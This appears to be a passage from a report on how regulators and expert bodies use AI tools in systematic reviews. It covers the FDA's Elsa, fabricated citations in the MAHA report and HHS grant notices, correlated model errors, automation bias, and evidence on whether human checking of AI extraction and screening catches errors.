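The FDA would have to apply the seven steps separately to each of Elsa's many contexts of use, because the risk varies between them. Summarising a meeting is low-risk. If a reviewer asks whether earlier trials of similar drugs reported liver damage, a wrong answer would have serious consequences, and Elsa's influence on the reviewer's conclusion depends on whether the reviewer also reads the trials. Staff also keep adding new uses by building their own agents.

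The FDA tests Elsa. Turow mentions REN Bench, an automated system that checks LLM outputs against the agency's own datasets, but gives no results from it. Her only accuracy figure is 98 percent, for blacking out confidential commercial information before the FDA releases documents. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how officials calculated it. If confidential passages are rare, a tool could miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy, as in screening.

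Model changes are another test of consistency. Under the draft guidance, companies may need to retrain and retest a model after a change that affects its performance. Athni reports that the FDA switched Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. The complaints of July 2025, and praise from the same period, were about a system that used a different model, so they are weak evidence about Elsa 4.0.

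The FDA can reasonably answer that its guidance covers models that produce evidence, whereas Elsa assists experts who still have access to the whole submission. In its May 2026 announcement, the FDA went further, saying that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation." If they do, Elsa's influence on any decision is low.

That depends on having enough people with enough time. Athni notes that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later began rehiring some of them. Athni also warns that reviewers who rarely read the primary evidence may gradually lose the ability to notice errors. Because many systems now feed into one platform, a retrieval mistake can spread through several stages of a review.

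HALO also creates a risk that companies don't face with their own tools. The law doesn't allow FDA reviewers to use one company's application to inform their review of another's. Turow worries that staff could now combine such data by accident, since the clumsiness of the old systems helped keep it apart. If that happened, the affected company might never find out.

The EMA has done slightly more to publish rules for its own use of AI. In 2024, it and the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies issued principles for staff who use LLMs. Staff should be careful about what data they enter, check the output critically and know whom to consult about problems. Outsiders can learn from the principles what the agencies expect of their employees, but not how accurate the tools are.

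### Food and chemical safety

Agencies that assess food and chemicals read far more published research than drug reviewers do, because often no company trial settles the question. They have therefore concentrated on AI tools that screen this research.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Commission and national governments, which make the final decisions. In 2018, it published a report it had commissioned from Hasselt University on machine learning for screening and other steps of a review. A roadmap for AI in evidence management followed in 2022. The two documents make EFSA's plans unusually easy to follow. However, the роadmap proposes projects and the report tests methods in general, so neither shows how many studies a tool missed in a particular opinion, such as one on a sweetener.

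The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used an active-learning program called SWIFT-Active Screener in its chemical reviews. The program ranks the unread records and estimates how many relevant ones remain. EPA reviewers have commonly stopped screening once they had found an estimated 95 percent of the relevant records.

In 2020, the program's developers published a validation that simulated screening for 26 finished reviews. On average, a reviewer would have found 95 percent of the relevant records after reading 40 percent of the list. This is good evidence that the program ranks records well. It doesn't establish that reviewers will stop at the right point, because in a live review they have only the program's estimate to guide them. That estimate comes from the ranked list rather than a random sample, so it could be too optimistic if a cluster of relevant studies appears late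 in the list.

The EPA's method at least allows outsiders to check for such losses. The agency publishes its review protocols and maintains a public database, HERO, that lists the references it has considered. A manufacturer or an environmental group that knows the literature on a chemical can look for a missing study and point it out when the EPA invites comments on its draft.

### Bodies that decide which treatments to fund

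After a regulator licenses a drug, other bodies assess whether public health systems should pay for it. Companies submit systematic reviews and economic models to support their case, so a screening tool that missed an unfavourable trial would help the company that used it.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published a position on AI in submitted evidence in August 2024. It accepts that AI may help with searching, screening and data extraction, among other tasks, but wants companies to use it only where it adds demonstrable value, and to support people rather than replace them. A company remains responsible for the content it submits. It has to declare that it used AI, explain why it chose that method and report how it used it, including what people contributed. If AI is likely to have a substantial effect on the evidence, NICE wants to discuss the plan beforehand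 and expects the company to validate the method.

Canada's Drug Agency, which advises most of the country's public drug plans, drew on NICE's work for its position. Like NICE, it asks for transparency and human oversight, and tells companies to use AI only when it is appropriate and valuable. The RAISE recommendations, which Cochrane endorses, include similar guidance for review teams.

These positions cover literature reviews more directly than the FDA's draft does, but they are less specific about testing. Neither body sets a minimum recall for a screening tool, so a company could declare everything correctly and still submit a review that missed a tenth of the relevant trials. NICE has another safeguard, because it commissions independent academic groups to examine companies' submissions. These groups can repeat part of a search and use the company's declaration to decide which part to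 check.

### Challenging a decision that involved AI

The table compares the agencies' rules. The last column shows the ordinary routes for disputing a decision, which existed before these tools.

| Body | Permitted tasks | Validation | Public disclosure | Ways to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, companies' evidence | Any task with a defined context of use | In proportion to model risk (draft guidance) | Guidance is public; companies report details to the FDA | Formal dispute within the FDA, then the courts |
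| FDA, Elsa | Search, summaries, drafting, data analysis | Internal tests and checks by staff | Features and overall usage | The same |
| EMA, staff use of LLMs | Staff may use LLMs with care | Staff check outputs | Principles for staff | Company can ask for a re-examination |
| EFSA | Help with evidence management | Commissioned tests of methods | Reports and a roadmap | Comments on drafts; court action against the final EU decision |
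| EPA | Ranking records for screening | Developers' simulations; estimated recall in each review | Protocols and reference lists | Comments on drafts, then the courts |
| NICE and Canada's Drug Agency, companies' evidence | Search, screening, extraction and other tasks where AI adds value | Company justifies and checks its method | Company declares its use of AI to the body | Appeal (NICE) or request for reconsideration (Canada) |

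Through any of these routes, a company can argue that the agency got the evidence wrong without proving that AI caused the error. Turow tells companies that they can challenge conclusions that good evidence doesn't support, and advises them to look for signs of AI in the FDA's letters. This applies to enforcement too. The FDA had publicly denied using AI for enforcement or external communications, but officials acknowledged at the meeting that they use it in connection with warning letters about drug promotion.

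If the FDA doesn't disclose when its reviewers use AI, companies have to guess. Brown told Eglovitch that some of the agency's feedback made so little sense that he wondered whether the reviewer had written it. He suggests that companies agree with the FDA on the use of AI tools before a review begins, since a company that waits may have to work out its objection under a deadline.

A company whose drug application fails has the best chance of catching a mistake by the agency's AI assistant, because it knows its own dossier. If the FDA cites a study that doesn't exist, the company can find out in minutes. But if the assistant overlooks a side effect and the FDA approves the drug, the company has little reason to complain, and patients can't see most of the dossier.

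## How an aggregation error reaches policy

Most people who act on a synthesis never see the studies behind it. A doctor follows a guideline and a minister reads a summary, each shorter than the document it draws on. An error can pass from one document to the next because the shorter one leaves out the details that would reveal it.

### What each handover leaves out

| Handover | Detail lost | Who could still catch an error |
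|---|---|---|
| Study to review | Most of the paper, including how the researchers ran the study | The study's own researchers; anyone who compares the review's table with the paper |
| Review to guideline or assessment | Individual results, leaving a pooled estimate and a rating | Panel members who know the studies; outside reviewers |
| Guideline or assessment to summary | Most citations and caveats | Authors; governments that approve the text |
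| Summary to law, funding or clinical practice | The uncertainty, because a rule either applies or doesn't | Courts, companies, patient groups, journalists |

In the review of compression stockings, the risk ratio for clots in surface veins was 0.45, with a confidence interval that included a small increase in risk. A guideline panel might turn this into a cautious suggestion, and a clinic's leaflet might simply tell travellers to wear stockings. Someone who reads only the leaflet can't tell that the evidence was uncertain, or notice if the interval was miscopied.

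People who handle the evidence later in the process can catch errors of policy or wording, but they seldom read the original papers. At the IPCC, chapter scientists usually check the references. They are assistants whose role the panel's procedures don't mention, according to the IPCC briefing. Each chapter also has two or three review editors, who make sure that authors consider outside comments. Expert reviewers nominate themselves, so whether anyone rereads a particular study depends largely on who volunteers. When governments negotiate the summary, a wrong number from one of 60,000 references is unlikely to come up unless it affects a sentence that a delegation cares about.

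Chatbots now add another step between a published report and policymakers. Buck and colleagues give the example of two policymakers who ask an LLM to summarise the IPCC's projections of permafrost melt and get subtly different answers. Developers can make the answers more consistent by reducing the randomness in the model's output, but if the model's summary misrepresents the report, everyone who asks then gets the same error.

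### A flu drug and eight unpublished trials

The history of the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) shows how long a correction can take, even with no AI involved. In 2003, Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, and reported that the drug reduced hospital admissions and complications such as pneumonia. Only two of the ten had appeared in full in a journal. A Cochrane review relied on this analysis in 2006, and governments stockpiled the drug in case of a pandemic. The UK alone spent more than £400 million.

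In 2009, a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the 2006 Cochrane review's claim about complications depended on trials the reviewers had not seen. The reviewers dropped the unpublished trials that December, then spent years trying to get Roche's full reports. Their 2014 review, published 11 years after Kaiser and colleagues' analysis, found that the drug shortened symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

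Researchers still disagree about the drug, and a 2015 analysis by another team found fewer complications and hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu. The error in the synthesis is much clearer. The reviewers knew they were relying on a company's pooled analysis, but that dependence was easy to overlook once the result was part of a Cochrane review. A better screening or extraction tool would not have helped, because the missing information was in Roche's files.

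### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On May 22, 2025, a commission led by Kennedy, the US health secretary, published its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. It was a political report rather than a systematic review, but the commission cited more than 500 sources and promised an evidence-based foundation for policy.

A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of the sources did not appear to exist. One was a paper on asthma drugs whose supposed first author, Harold Farber, said he had not written it. The commission had also misread real studies. It cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review did not cover therapy. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep.

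There is strong evidence that someone used AI to gather at least some of the MAHA report's references. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) explains that some web addresses in the footnotes contained "oaicite", text that ChatGPT users have reported seeing in its output. According to Futurism, *The Washington Post* called this a definitive sign of AI and found that 37 of the 522 footnotes were repeats. The *Post* also reported, in an article reprinted by the Daily Herald, that the president of a charity noticed a footnote that linked to one of the charity's fact sheets but credited it to two government departments.

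The markers don't show who used the tool, or whether it also wrote any of the text. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and referred a question about AI to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which did not answer Tuquero's questions. Lynch (2025), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Kennedy asking for drafts and how extensively AI was used.

Officials replaced all seven missing sources within about a day of the NOTUS story. They mostly kept the claims:

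| Original claim | After the correction |
|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | Cites a real report with figures of 21% and 17% |
| An estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | Says there is "evidence of overprescription", without a figure |
| Advertising is linked to inappropriate requests from parents for antidepressants | Says advertising "is believed to encourage" use of psychiatric drugs, citing a study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
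| Therapy is more effective than medication for children | Cites a different study, which covered only adults |

The first row shows that a claim with an invented source can still be roughly right. In the last row, the correction introduced a new error. NOTUS counted at least 18 changed citations and found that several still misrepresented the research. Farber objected again because the commission was now using his real study of one Texas insurance programme to describe the whole country. Officials had marked some earlier corrections in the text, but they removed those notes and stopped marking new ones.

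In a scientific review, losing the source for a claim would be a reason to reconsider it, but these officials looked for another source, which suggests that they had already reached their conclusions. Kennedy had criticised psychiatric drugs for years, so the false references probably did more to support existing plans than to prompt new ones.

According to NPR's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025), the report was still supposed to be the basis for policy recommendations later that year, and the White House had asked Congress for another $500 million for Kennedy's initiative. Georges Benjamin, who led the American Public Health Association, said the report "cannot be used for any policymaking", according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. The commission published its strategy in September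 2025.

### False references in funding rules

In June 2026, HHS began requiring every recipient of its grants for preventing teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how a healthy body functions. By law, three-quarters of the money must go to programmes that rigorous evaluations have already found effective. HHS therefore needed evidence, but it conceded in its notice that there was a "near absence" of national teaching standards for body literacy.

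The notices cited seven articles. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs looked them up and found that two did not exist. Three others had real authors but were attributed to journals that had never published them, and the closest real articles did not support the department's claims. One of those real articles was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, although HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions.

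Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and blocked the policy on August 19, 36 days after the plaintiffs sued. Nobody has established that HHS used AI for these notices. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), is misleading because Cooper's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars the department from implementing the policy but does not limit its use of AI. Cooper also objected that HHS had imposed conditions Congress did not intend, so the policy might have been blocked even if the references had been genuine.

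The correction was quick because the grant recipients stood to lose money and could afford to sue. But it did not restore about $67 million in grants that HHS had already terminated, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant* (2026).

In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte corrected a report on welfare rules that it had written for the Australian government, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to refund part of its fee. A month later, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described false studies attributed to real researchers in the firm's health workforce plan for a Canadian province.

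People can also distort a synthesis on purpose, for instance by choosing search terms or instructions that favour one answer. Outsiders may not be able to tell this from a mistake.

### When many reviews use the same tool

When a widely used tool makes the same plausible mistake in many reviews, the mistake is harder to notice than an invented reference, which anyone can look up.

Suppose a government relies on 20 reviews, each with a 5 percent chance of a particular kind of error. In one case, 20 teams make errors independently of each other. In the other, all the teams use the same tool, which makes the error in either every review or none.

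| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong reviews | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no review is wrong | 36% | 95% |
| Chance that all 20 are wrong | About 1 in 10²⁶ | 5% |

The shared tool usually gives the better outcome, because there is a 95 percent chance that every review is free of this error. But when the tool fails, all the reviews are wrong in the same way, so they agree. A policymaker who doesn't know that the teams used the same tool will probably take this agreement as strong confirmation, although the other 19 reviews provide no protection against the error.

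Real cases are somewhere in between. If a fifth of the risk is shared, so that the tool has a 1 percent chance of causing the error in every review, and the rest is independent, the chance that all 20 reviews are wrong is still about 1 percent. That is far higher than if all the risk were independent, even though each review is just as reliable.

A shared error is easier to fix than an isolated one. If one of 20 independent reviews is wrong, someone who carefully repeats two of them has only a 10 percent chance of picking it. If all 20 are wrong for the same reason, repeating any one of them by a different method can reveal the problem, and the other teams then know what to look for. This doesn't work if the person repeating the review uses the same tool.

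Using LLMs from different companies reduces the risk less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, far more often than they would by chance. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. As models improve, their errors may therefore become more similar, even while the total number of errors falls.

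Those were mostly exam-style questions, so the 60 percent doesn't carry over directly to systematic reviews. In the screening studies by Huotala and colleagues and by Huang and Lin, though, different models also missed some of the same papers. Some of these shared misses must be due to vague abstracts rather than similarities between the models. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give the same records to several models and several independent human teams, then check whether the models share more misses with each other than the human teams do.

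### Deliberation and shadow assessments

The IPCC's deliberations, which Buck and colleagues consider part of its value, help at UN climate talks. Negotiators usually don't reopen the science, because their governments have already agreed to the IPCC's summary line by line. If software produced the same text, no government would have committed itself to it, and any of them could dispute it when the negotiations became difficult.

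They describe four scenarios for the years up to 2030. In one, people come to trust AI summaries more than summaries by human experts. Groups with a political or scientific agenda then run the same literature through their own tools and publish "shadow" versions of the IPCC's reports. They might do this while a report is still under review, and later claim that the IPCC ignored superior input. Readers could choose whichever version suited them, and governments could bring their own AI analyses to the meeting that approves the summary.

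If this happened, banning AI within the IPCC would not protect it. Buck and colleagues think the panel would come under pressure to develop benchmarks that show how good its assessments are. They also raise the possibility of each chapter team producing an official shadow version with AI and justifying every point where they disagree with it. This might show what the experts contribute, but it could also exhaust and demoralise them.

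A shadow assessment could also be useful. If it identifies an important paper that the authors missed, they can read the paper and correct the chapter. The volume of outside comments is the difficulty, because authors have to answer every one and anyone with an LLM can now write thousands more at very little cost.

The scenarios are thought experiments, and Buck and colleagues have no data on how governments would react to an AI-assisted report. They themselves warn the IPCC not to base its decisions on ungrounded ideas about what the public or politicians might think. Their argument is persuasive for confidence ratings and the wording of the summary, where authors and governments commit to a judgement. It gives little reason to keep people removing duplicate records by hand, because that work contributes nothing to a shared understanding of climate change.

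### The cost of slow synthesis

Relying on people for every step can also do harm, because policymakers may have to act on old or incomplete evidence while they wait. For decades, for example, experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. By 1970 there was enough evidence to show that this probably raised the risk of sudden infant death, but campaigns against it began only around 1990. Gilbert and colleagues (2005) concluded that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK alone.

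A faster review would have shortened that 20-year delay only slightly, because most reviews take a year or two and the main problem was that nobody had done one. Tools that continuously scan new studies and alert experts when the evidence contradicts current advice matter more here than tools that speed up a review. Someone would still have had to persuade doctors to change that advice.

The amount of literature is a more direct problem for the IPCC. The briefing says it is physically impossible to review by traditional manual methods alone, and that AI could help authors include new findings sooner and find more papers from poorer countries or in languages other than English. It doesn't measure either benefit, and the evidence on screening suggests that some tools could leave out more of these papers, though people also leave out many. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native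 speakers of English needed 91 percent more time to read papers and 51 percent more to write them, so a ban on AI would burden some authors much more than others.

Software could also make a synthesis easier to audit. IPCC authors often leave no record of why they decided not to cite a paper, whereas an agent can log every search and every rejected study. Buck and colleagues accept that such a record could make the IPCC's reasoning easier to trace and so more credible to some people. After the MAHA report, journalists had to compare archived copies and contact the researchers named in its citations, and they still could not establish how the false references got in. A log of the searches would probably have shown how, if the commission had kept and released one.

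## Whether human checking catches the errors

Expert bodies mostly rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. How many they catch depends on what they look at and whether they reach their own judgment before they see the software's answer.

Suppose a tool gets 5 percent of items wrong, or 50 in a table of 1,000. If a checker works independently and misses a tenth of those errors, 5 remain. If the checker sees the tool's answer first, and because of that misses 60 percent of the errors, 30 remain. To get back to 5 with a checker who defers this much, the team would need a tool that gets only about 0.8 percent of items wrong.

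### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Errors it can expose | Errors it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| AI as second reviewer: a person and a tool each do the whole task separately | Any item on which they differ, including studies the tool wrongly rejected | Errors that both make |
| AI first, then a person verifies | Wrong values that the person compares with the paper | Omissions, unless the person also looks for what is missing |
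| A person settles disagreements between several models | Items on which the models differ | Errors that the models share |
| Audit of a sample | Frequent errors, and roughly how frequent they are | Rare errors, and any error outside the sample |

When AI is the second reviewer, the person's work stays independent. If the tool errs on 5 percent of items and the person on 10 percent, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.5 percent. They disagree on about 14 percent, which someone has to recheck. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition* used this approach for risk of bias, with two authors rating the studies before they read the AI's ratings.

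Checking the AI's output is quicker than doing the work from scratch, because the person starts from a completed table. In screening, though, a person who reads only the records the tool kept can't find the studies it missed.

People can also check only the items on which models disagree. Cinar and colleagues suggest that low agreement between LLMs may be a sign of invented answers, and running each model on all 536 of their papers cost less than $10. But models often make the same mistakes, as the screening studies showed. In *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, four AI systems rated risk of bias and Claude Opus 4.5 then merged their ratings for people to review. Two of the four systems were Claude models and the other two used versions of GPT-5, so their ratings were far from four independent opinions. If reviewers read only a merged version,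 they also can't use disagreements to decide what to check.

Auditing a sample takes the least work of the options. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of how well people perform with AI, reports checks of 30 papers at each step and describes them as a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study. That description is right, because if 5 percent of papers contained an error, a sample of 30 would include none of them about one time in five. Auditing rejected records requires a far larger sample.

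### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. In a systematic review, a person might accept a wrong number or not think to check a study that the tool rejected.

There is little direct evidence from evidence synthesis, but radiologists do a comparable job when they judge images with a suggested answer in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other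 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms, so a checker could plausibly miss 60 percent of a tool's errors. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, where a product would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

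Other experiments suggest that automation bias is weaker among people who care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. Review authors are closer to these experts, since their names go on the result. But few of the experts had to check thousands of repetitive items before a deadline.

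Requiring people to approve each step does not guarantee that they check it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, had 63 people, mostly students and researchers, try a review tool that stops at several points until the user approves its output. After about 15 minutes, 35 percent reported high trust in AI summaries without additional human checking. Those who expected to save more time tended to report more trust. The survey measured attitudes, not whether anyone skipped a check. Islam and colleagues also cite a study in which designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance, but users liked those designs less. A body that chooses its tools by user satisfaction may therefore get weaker checks.

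*A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* reports concerns that where a tool ranks a record can also affect whether a reviewer includes it. In active learning, reviewers know that records near the bottom of the list are probably irrelevant, so they may read them less carefully.

### Extraction with and without AI

Cinar and colleagues cite a study in which people who used an LLM to extract data reached 91 percent accuracy, compared with 89 percent for people without one. In that study, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues compared the two methods within six ongoing systematic reviews. In one group, versions of Claude from 2023 and 2024 extracted the data and a person checked the results. In the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators who did not know which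 method had produced an answer judged 9,341 items from 63 studies.

| | AI, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of reported data found (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. In both groups, most errors were omissions. One would expect this if verifiers concentrated on the filled cells and did not search the paper for what the LLM had left out.

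This is the best evidence that AI with a human verifier can match people in real reviews, but the 2-point advantage is less certain than it looks. The confidence intervals (90.4 to 91.6 and 88.3 to 89.6) are narrow because they seem to treat every item as independent, although the items came from only 63 studies. Adjudicators also had to make subjective decisions. The two methods gave different answers for 23 percent of items, more than their combined error rates (20 percent), so adjudicators must sometimes have accepted two different answers as correct.

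*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 trials in children. The researchers plan to check accuracy only where the two methods disagree, so if both teams misread a table in the same way, the error will count as agreement. Checking even 100 of the agreed items against the papers would give a rough idea of how common such errors are.

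Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, tested LEADS, an LLM they trained on thousands of published reviews. Two researchers extracted data with 85 percent accuracy and took 27 percent less time when they saw its answers, compared with 80 percent accuracy when they didn't. In a separate manual check, LEADS alone was right for only 66 percent of study characteristics and 57 percent of trial results. The researchers therefore probably corrected many of its errors, but with only two participants, the result may depend as much on them as on the method.

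Human checkers also miss errors in other people's work. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students that reached the conclusion stated in its title. The fair comparison for an AI with a verifier is therefore an ordinary review team, not a perfect one.

### Screening and appraisal with and without AI

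Wang and colleagues also gave 14 doctors sets of 30 records and asked them to choose 10 from each. With the AI's ratings and reasons, the doctors found 81 percent of the relevant studies, compared with 77 percent without them, and took 23 percent less time. A real search might return thousands of records, few of them relevant, so the study provides little evidence about whether people stay alert over a long list.

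*Generative AI-assisted Screening Improves Efficiency in Neurology Systematic Reviews*, a conference abstract, reports much larger gains. Two reviewers with AI found every relevant study in 90 and 116 minutes, while two without it found 88 and 92 percent in 463 and 370 minutes. The AI-assisted reviewers also agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.998), which could mean that both were right or that both followed the tool. If the tool had wrongly rejected a study, the second reviewer might have provided little protection, because two people who see the same suggestion no longer work independently.

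*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019) reports a study by RobotReviewer's developers in which 41 volunteers rated the risk of bias in two trials with the tool's suggestions and two without. The volunteers kept 91 percent of the suggested ratings. In a 2016 evaluation, the tool had matched Cochrane's ratings only 71 percent of the time, so some volunteers probably accepted ratings that they would not have chosen themselves. The developers argue against this because the volunteers edited more than a third of the highlighted passages, still spent over 12 minutes per trial, and were only 25 percent faster after adjustment for differences between people. This shows that the volunteers read the papers, but the suggestions could still have influenced their ratings.

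*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reports a later randomised trial that measured accuracy. One of the two reviewers of each study received a form that RobotReviewer had already filled in, and the other received a blank one. Accuracy was 88.8 percent with the suggestions and 90.2 percent without, so any harm was probably small, though the confidence interval included a drop of up to 9 points. The time saved was 1.4 minutes, but the interval included no saving. Only seven of the 15 teams finished the trial.

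People do overrule a tool that is often wrong. In *ROBOTO2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed GPT-3.5's answers to questions about bias in 276 children's trials and replaced 42 percent of the answers. Their corrections reduced the number of trials rated as high risk from 101 to 47. Newer models still need this checking in some fields. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini matched the final ratings only 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 to 91.4 percent for people, even though people had picked out the passages it was given.

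Frequent errors remind people to check a tool's output. People may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors from a tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time than from one that is wrong 42 percent of the time, even if fewer errors remain overall.

### When checking takes too long

In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took 27 seconds per study. Human review brought the total to just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than extraction by a person. Almost all of that time was human checking, and another 22 minutes of checking per study would have eliminated the saving. If a team spends 20 hours writing and testing its prompts, it needs about 55 studies to recover that time.

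By the same figures, extracting data independently takes longer than verifying the AI's answers. Two people who each extract a study independently need about 72 minutes in total. One person with AI as the second reviewer needs 36 minutes plus the time to settle disagreements, and one person who verifies the AI's answers needs 14 minutes.

The IPCC briefing asks at which stages human oversight becomes "insufficient or overwhelmed" but doesn't answer the question. A chapter team could estimate this before it starts. Suppose 15 authors can each spare 10 hours before a draft is due. At 14 minutes per study, they can check about 640 studies. If the software gives them 2,000, they have four and a half minutes for each and will either skim or skip most of them. The team would do better to reduce the number of studies or decide openly which ones will go unchecked. The risk of overwhelming the authors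 is greatest when software can produce more output with almost no extra effort while their hours stay fixed.

### Can people judge papers they no longer read?

In Wang and colleagues' extraction test, the researchers without AI spent much of their time reading whole papers, while those with AI used its answers to find the relevant passage. This explains the time saved, but a person who reads only that passage can confirm that a number is there and still miss a report elsewhere in the paper that a fifth of the participants dropped out.

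*When AI Meets Systematic Reviews* (Salehi-Pourmehr, Kabiri and Hajebrahimi, 2026) describes a PhD student who used AI to complete a review of 59 studies in about two days. The tables looked complete and professional. A teacher who checked the work found that the search did not match the question well, the extraction had missed information in the full papers, and the reasons for the GRADE rating were unclear. An experienced librarian had to redo the search. The teacher noticed the problems because of many years spent doing and supervising reviews, experience that a student who delegates the work may never get.

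Evidence that experts lose skills when they use AI comes mainly from medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors detected growths in 28 percent of them before the clinics introduced AI and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Whether review authors lose skills in the same way is unknown. A team could guard against this by having every member extract data from some papers without AI, which would also provide independent answers for an audit.

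*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* notes that staff also need skill to configure AI tools, write good prompts and decide when to use them. The IPCC briefing raises the concern that this could shift judgement from subject experts to whoever is most comfortable with the software. A climate scientist and a colleague who knows the tool could check the output together, but that would take up two people's time.

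### Which arrangement suits which task

In reviews where each missed study matters, the evidence favours using AI as a second screener and keeping any record that either the person or the tool selects. One person plus GPT-5.4 found 97 percent of eligible studies in Figalová and colleagues' data, about as many as two people did. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) likewise conclude in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* that people still need to review all abstracts. Reviewing every abstract is impractical for a map of 100,000 climate papers, but checking a random sample of the rejected records is a reasonable substitute as long as nobody treats the map as complete.

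For descriptive data such as country, design and sample size, having a person verify the AI's answers is good enough. Gartlehner and colleagues found this method at least as accurate as human extraction. Mistakes in these items also rarely change a conclusion.

Outcome data need more caution, because swapping two groups by mistake can reverse a result. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently. A tool could reasonably replace one of them if the other works without seeing its answers. A team that can't do this for every study could do it for the trials with the most weight in the meta-analysis. For risk of bias and certainty ratings, people should record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

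The case for keeping people independent is less well tested than the case for verification. When researchers compared the two using only people, independent extraction was only slightly more accurate than verification. The argument that independence matters more with AI depends largely on experiments like the one with mammograms. Researchers could test it directly at fairly low cost by giving reviewers the same papers and the same AI answers, some of them wrong, and randomly assigning half the reviewers to see the answers only after recording their own.

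## Testing the tools before and during use

People catch only some of a tool's errors, so a review team needs to know the tool's approximate error rate before deciding how much checking to do. Most published error rates come from retrospective tests, which score a tool against the decisions in a finished review. These tests take little work because people have already made those decisions, and anyone with the data can repeat them, but they tend to overstate how well the tools perform.

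### Rerunning finished reviews

Evaluators use the reviewers' decisions as the reference standard, so the reviewers' mistakes distort the tool's score. Macnamara (2026) describes a study in which several LLMs extracted data less accurately than human meta-analysts, but adds the condition "assuming human raters were accurate". Evaluators can partly correct for this by asking someone to check the disagreements against the papers without knowing which answers came from the tool.

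An LLM's training data may also contain the answers to the test. Cochrane reviews list the studies they included, and many are free to read online. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by researchers at Pfizer and Elicit, compared an AI tool with open-access Cochrane reviews from 12 subject areas. The reviews cover a good spread of topics, but developers have probably trained their models on this kind of text. A tool that searches the web could also retrieve the finished review. Evaluators can look for signs that a model saw the answers in training by comparing its scores on reviews published before and after its training data end, as long as the two groups are about equally hard.

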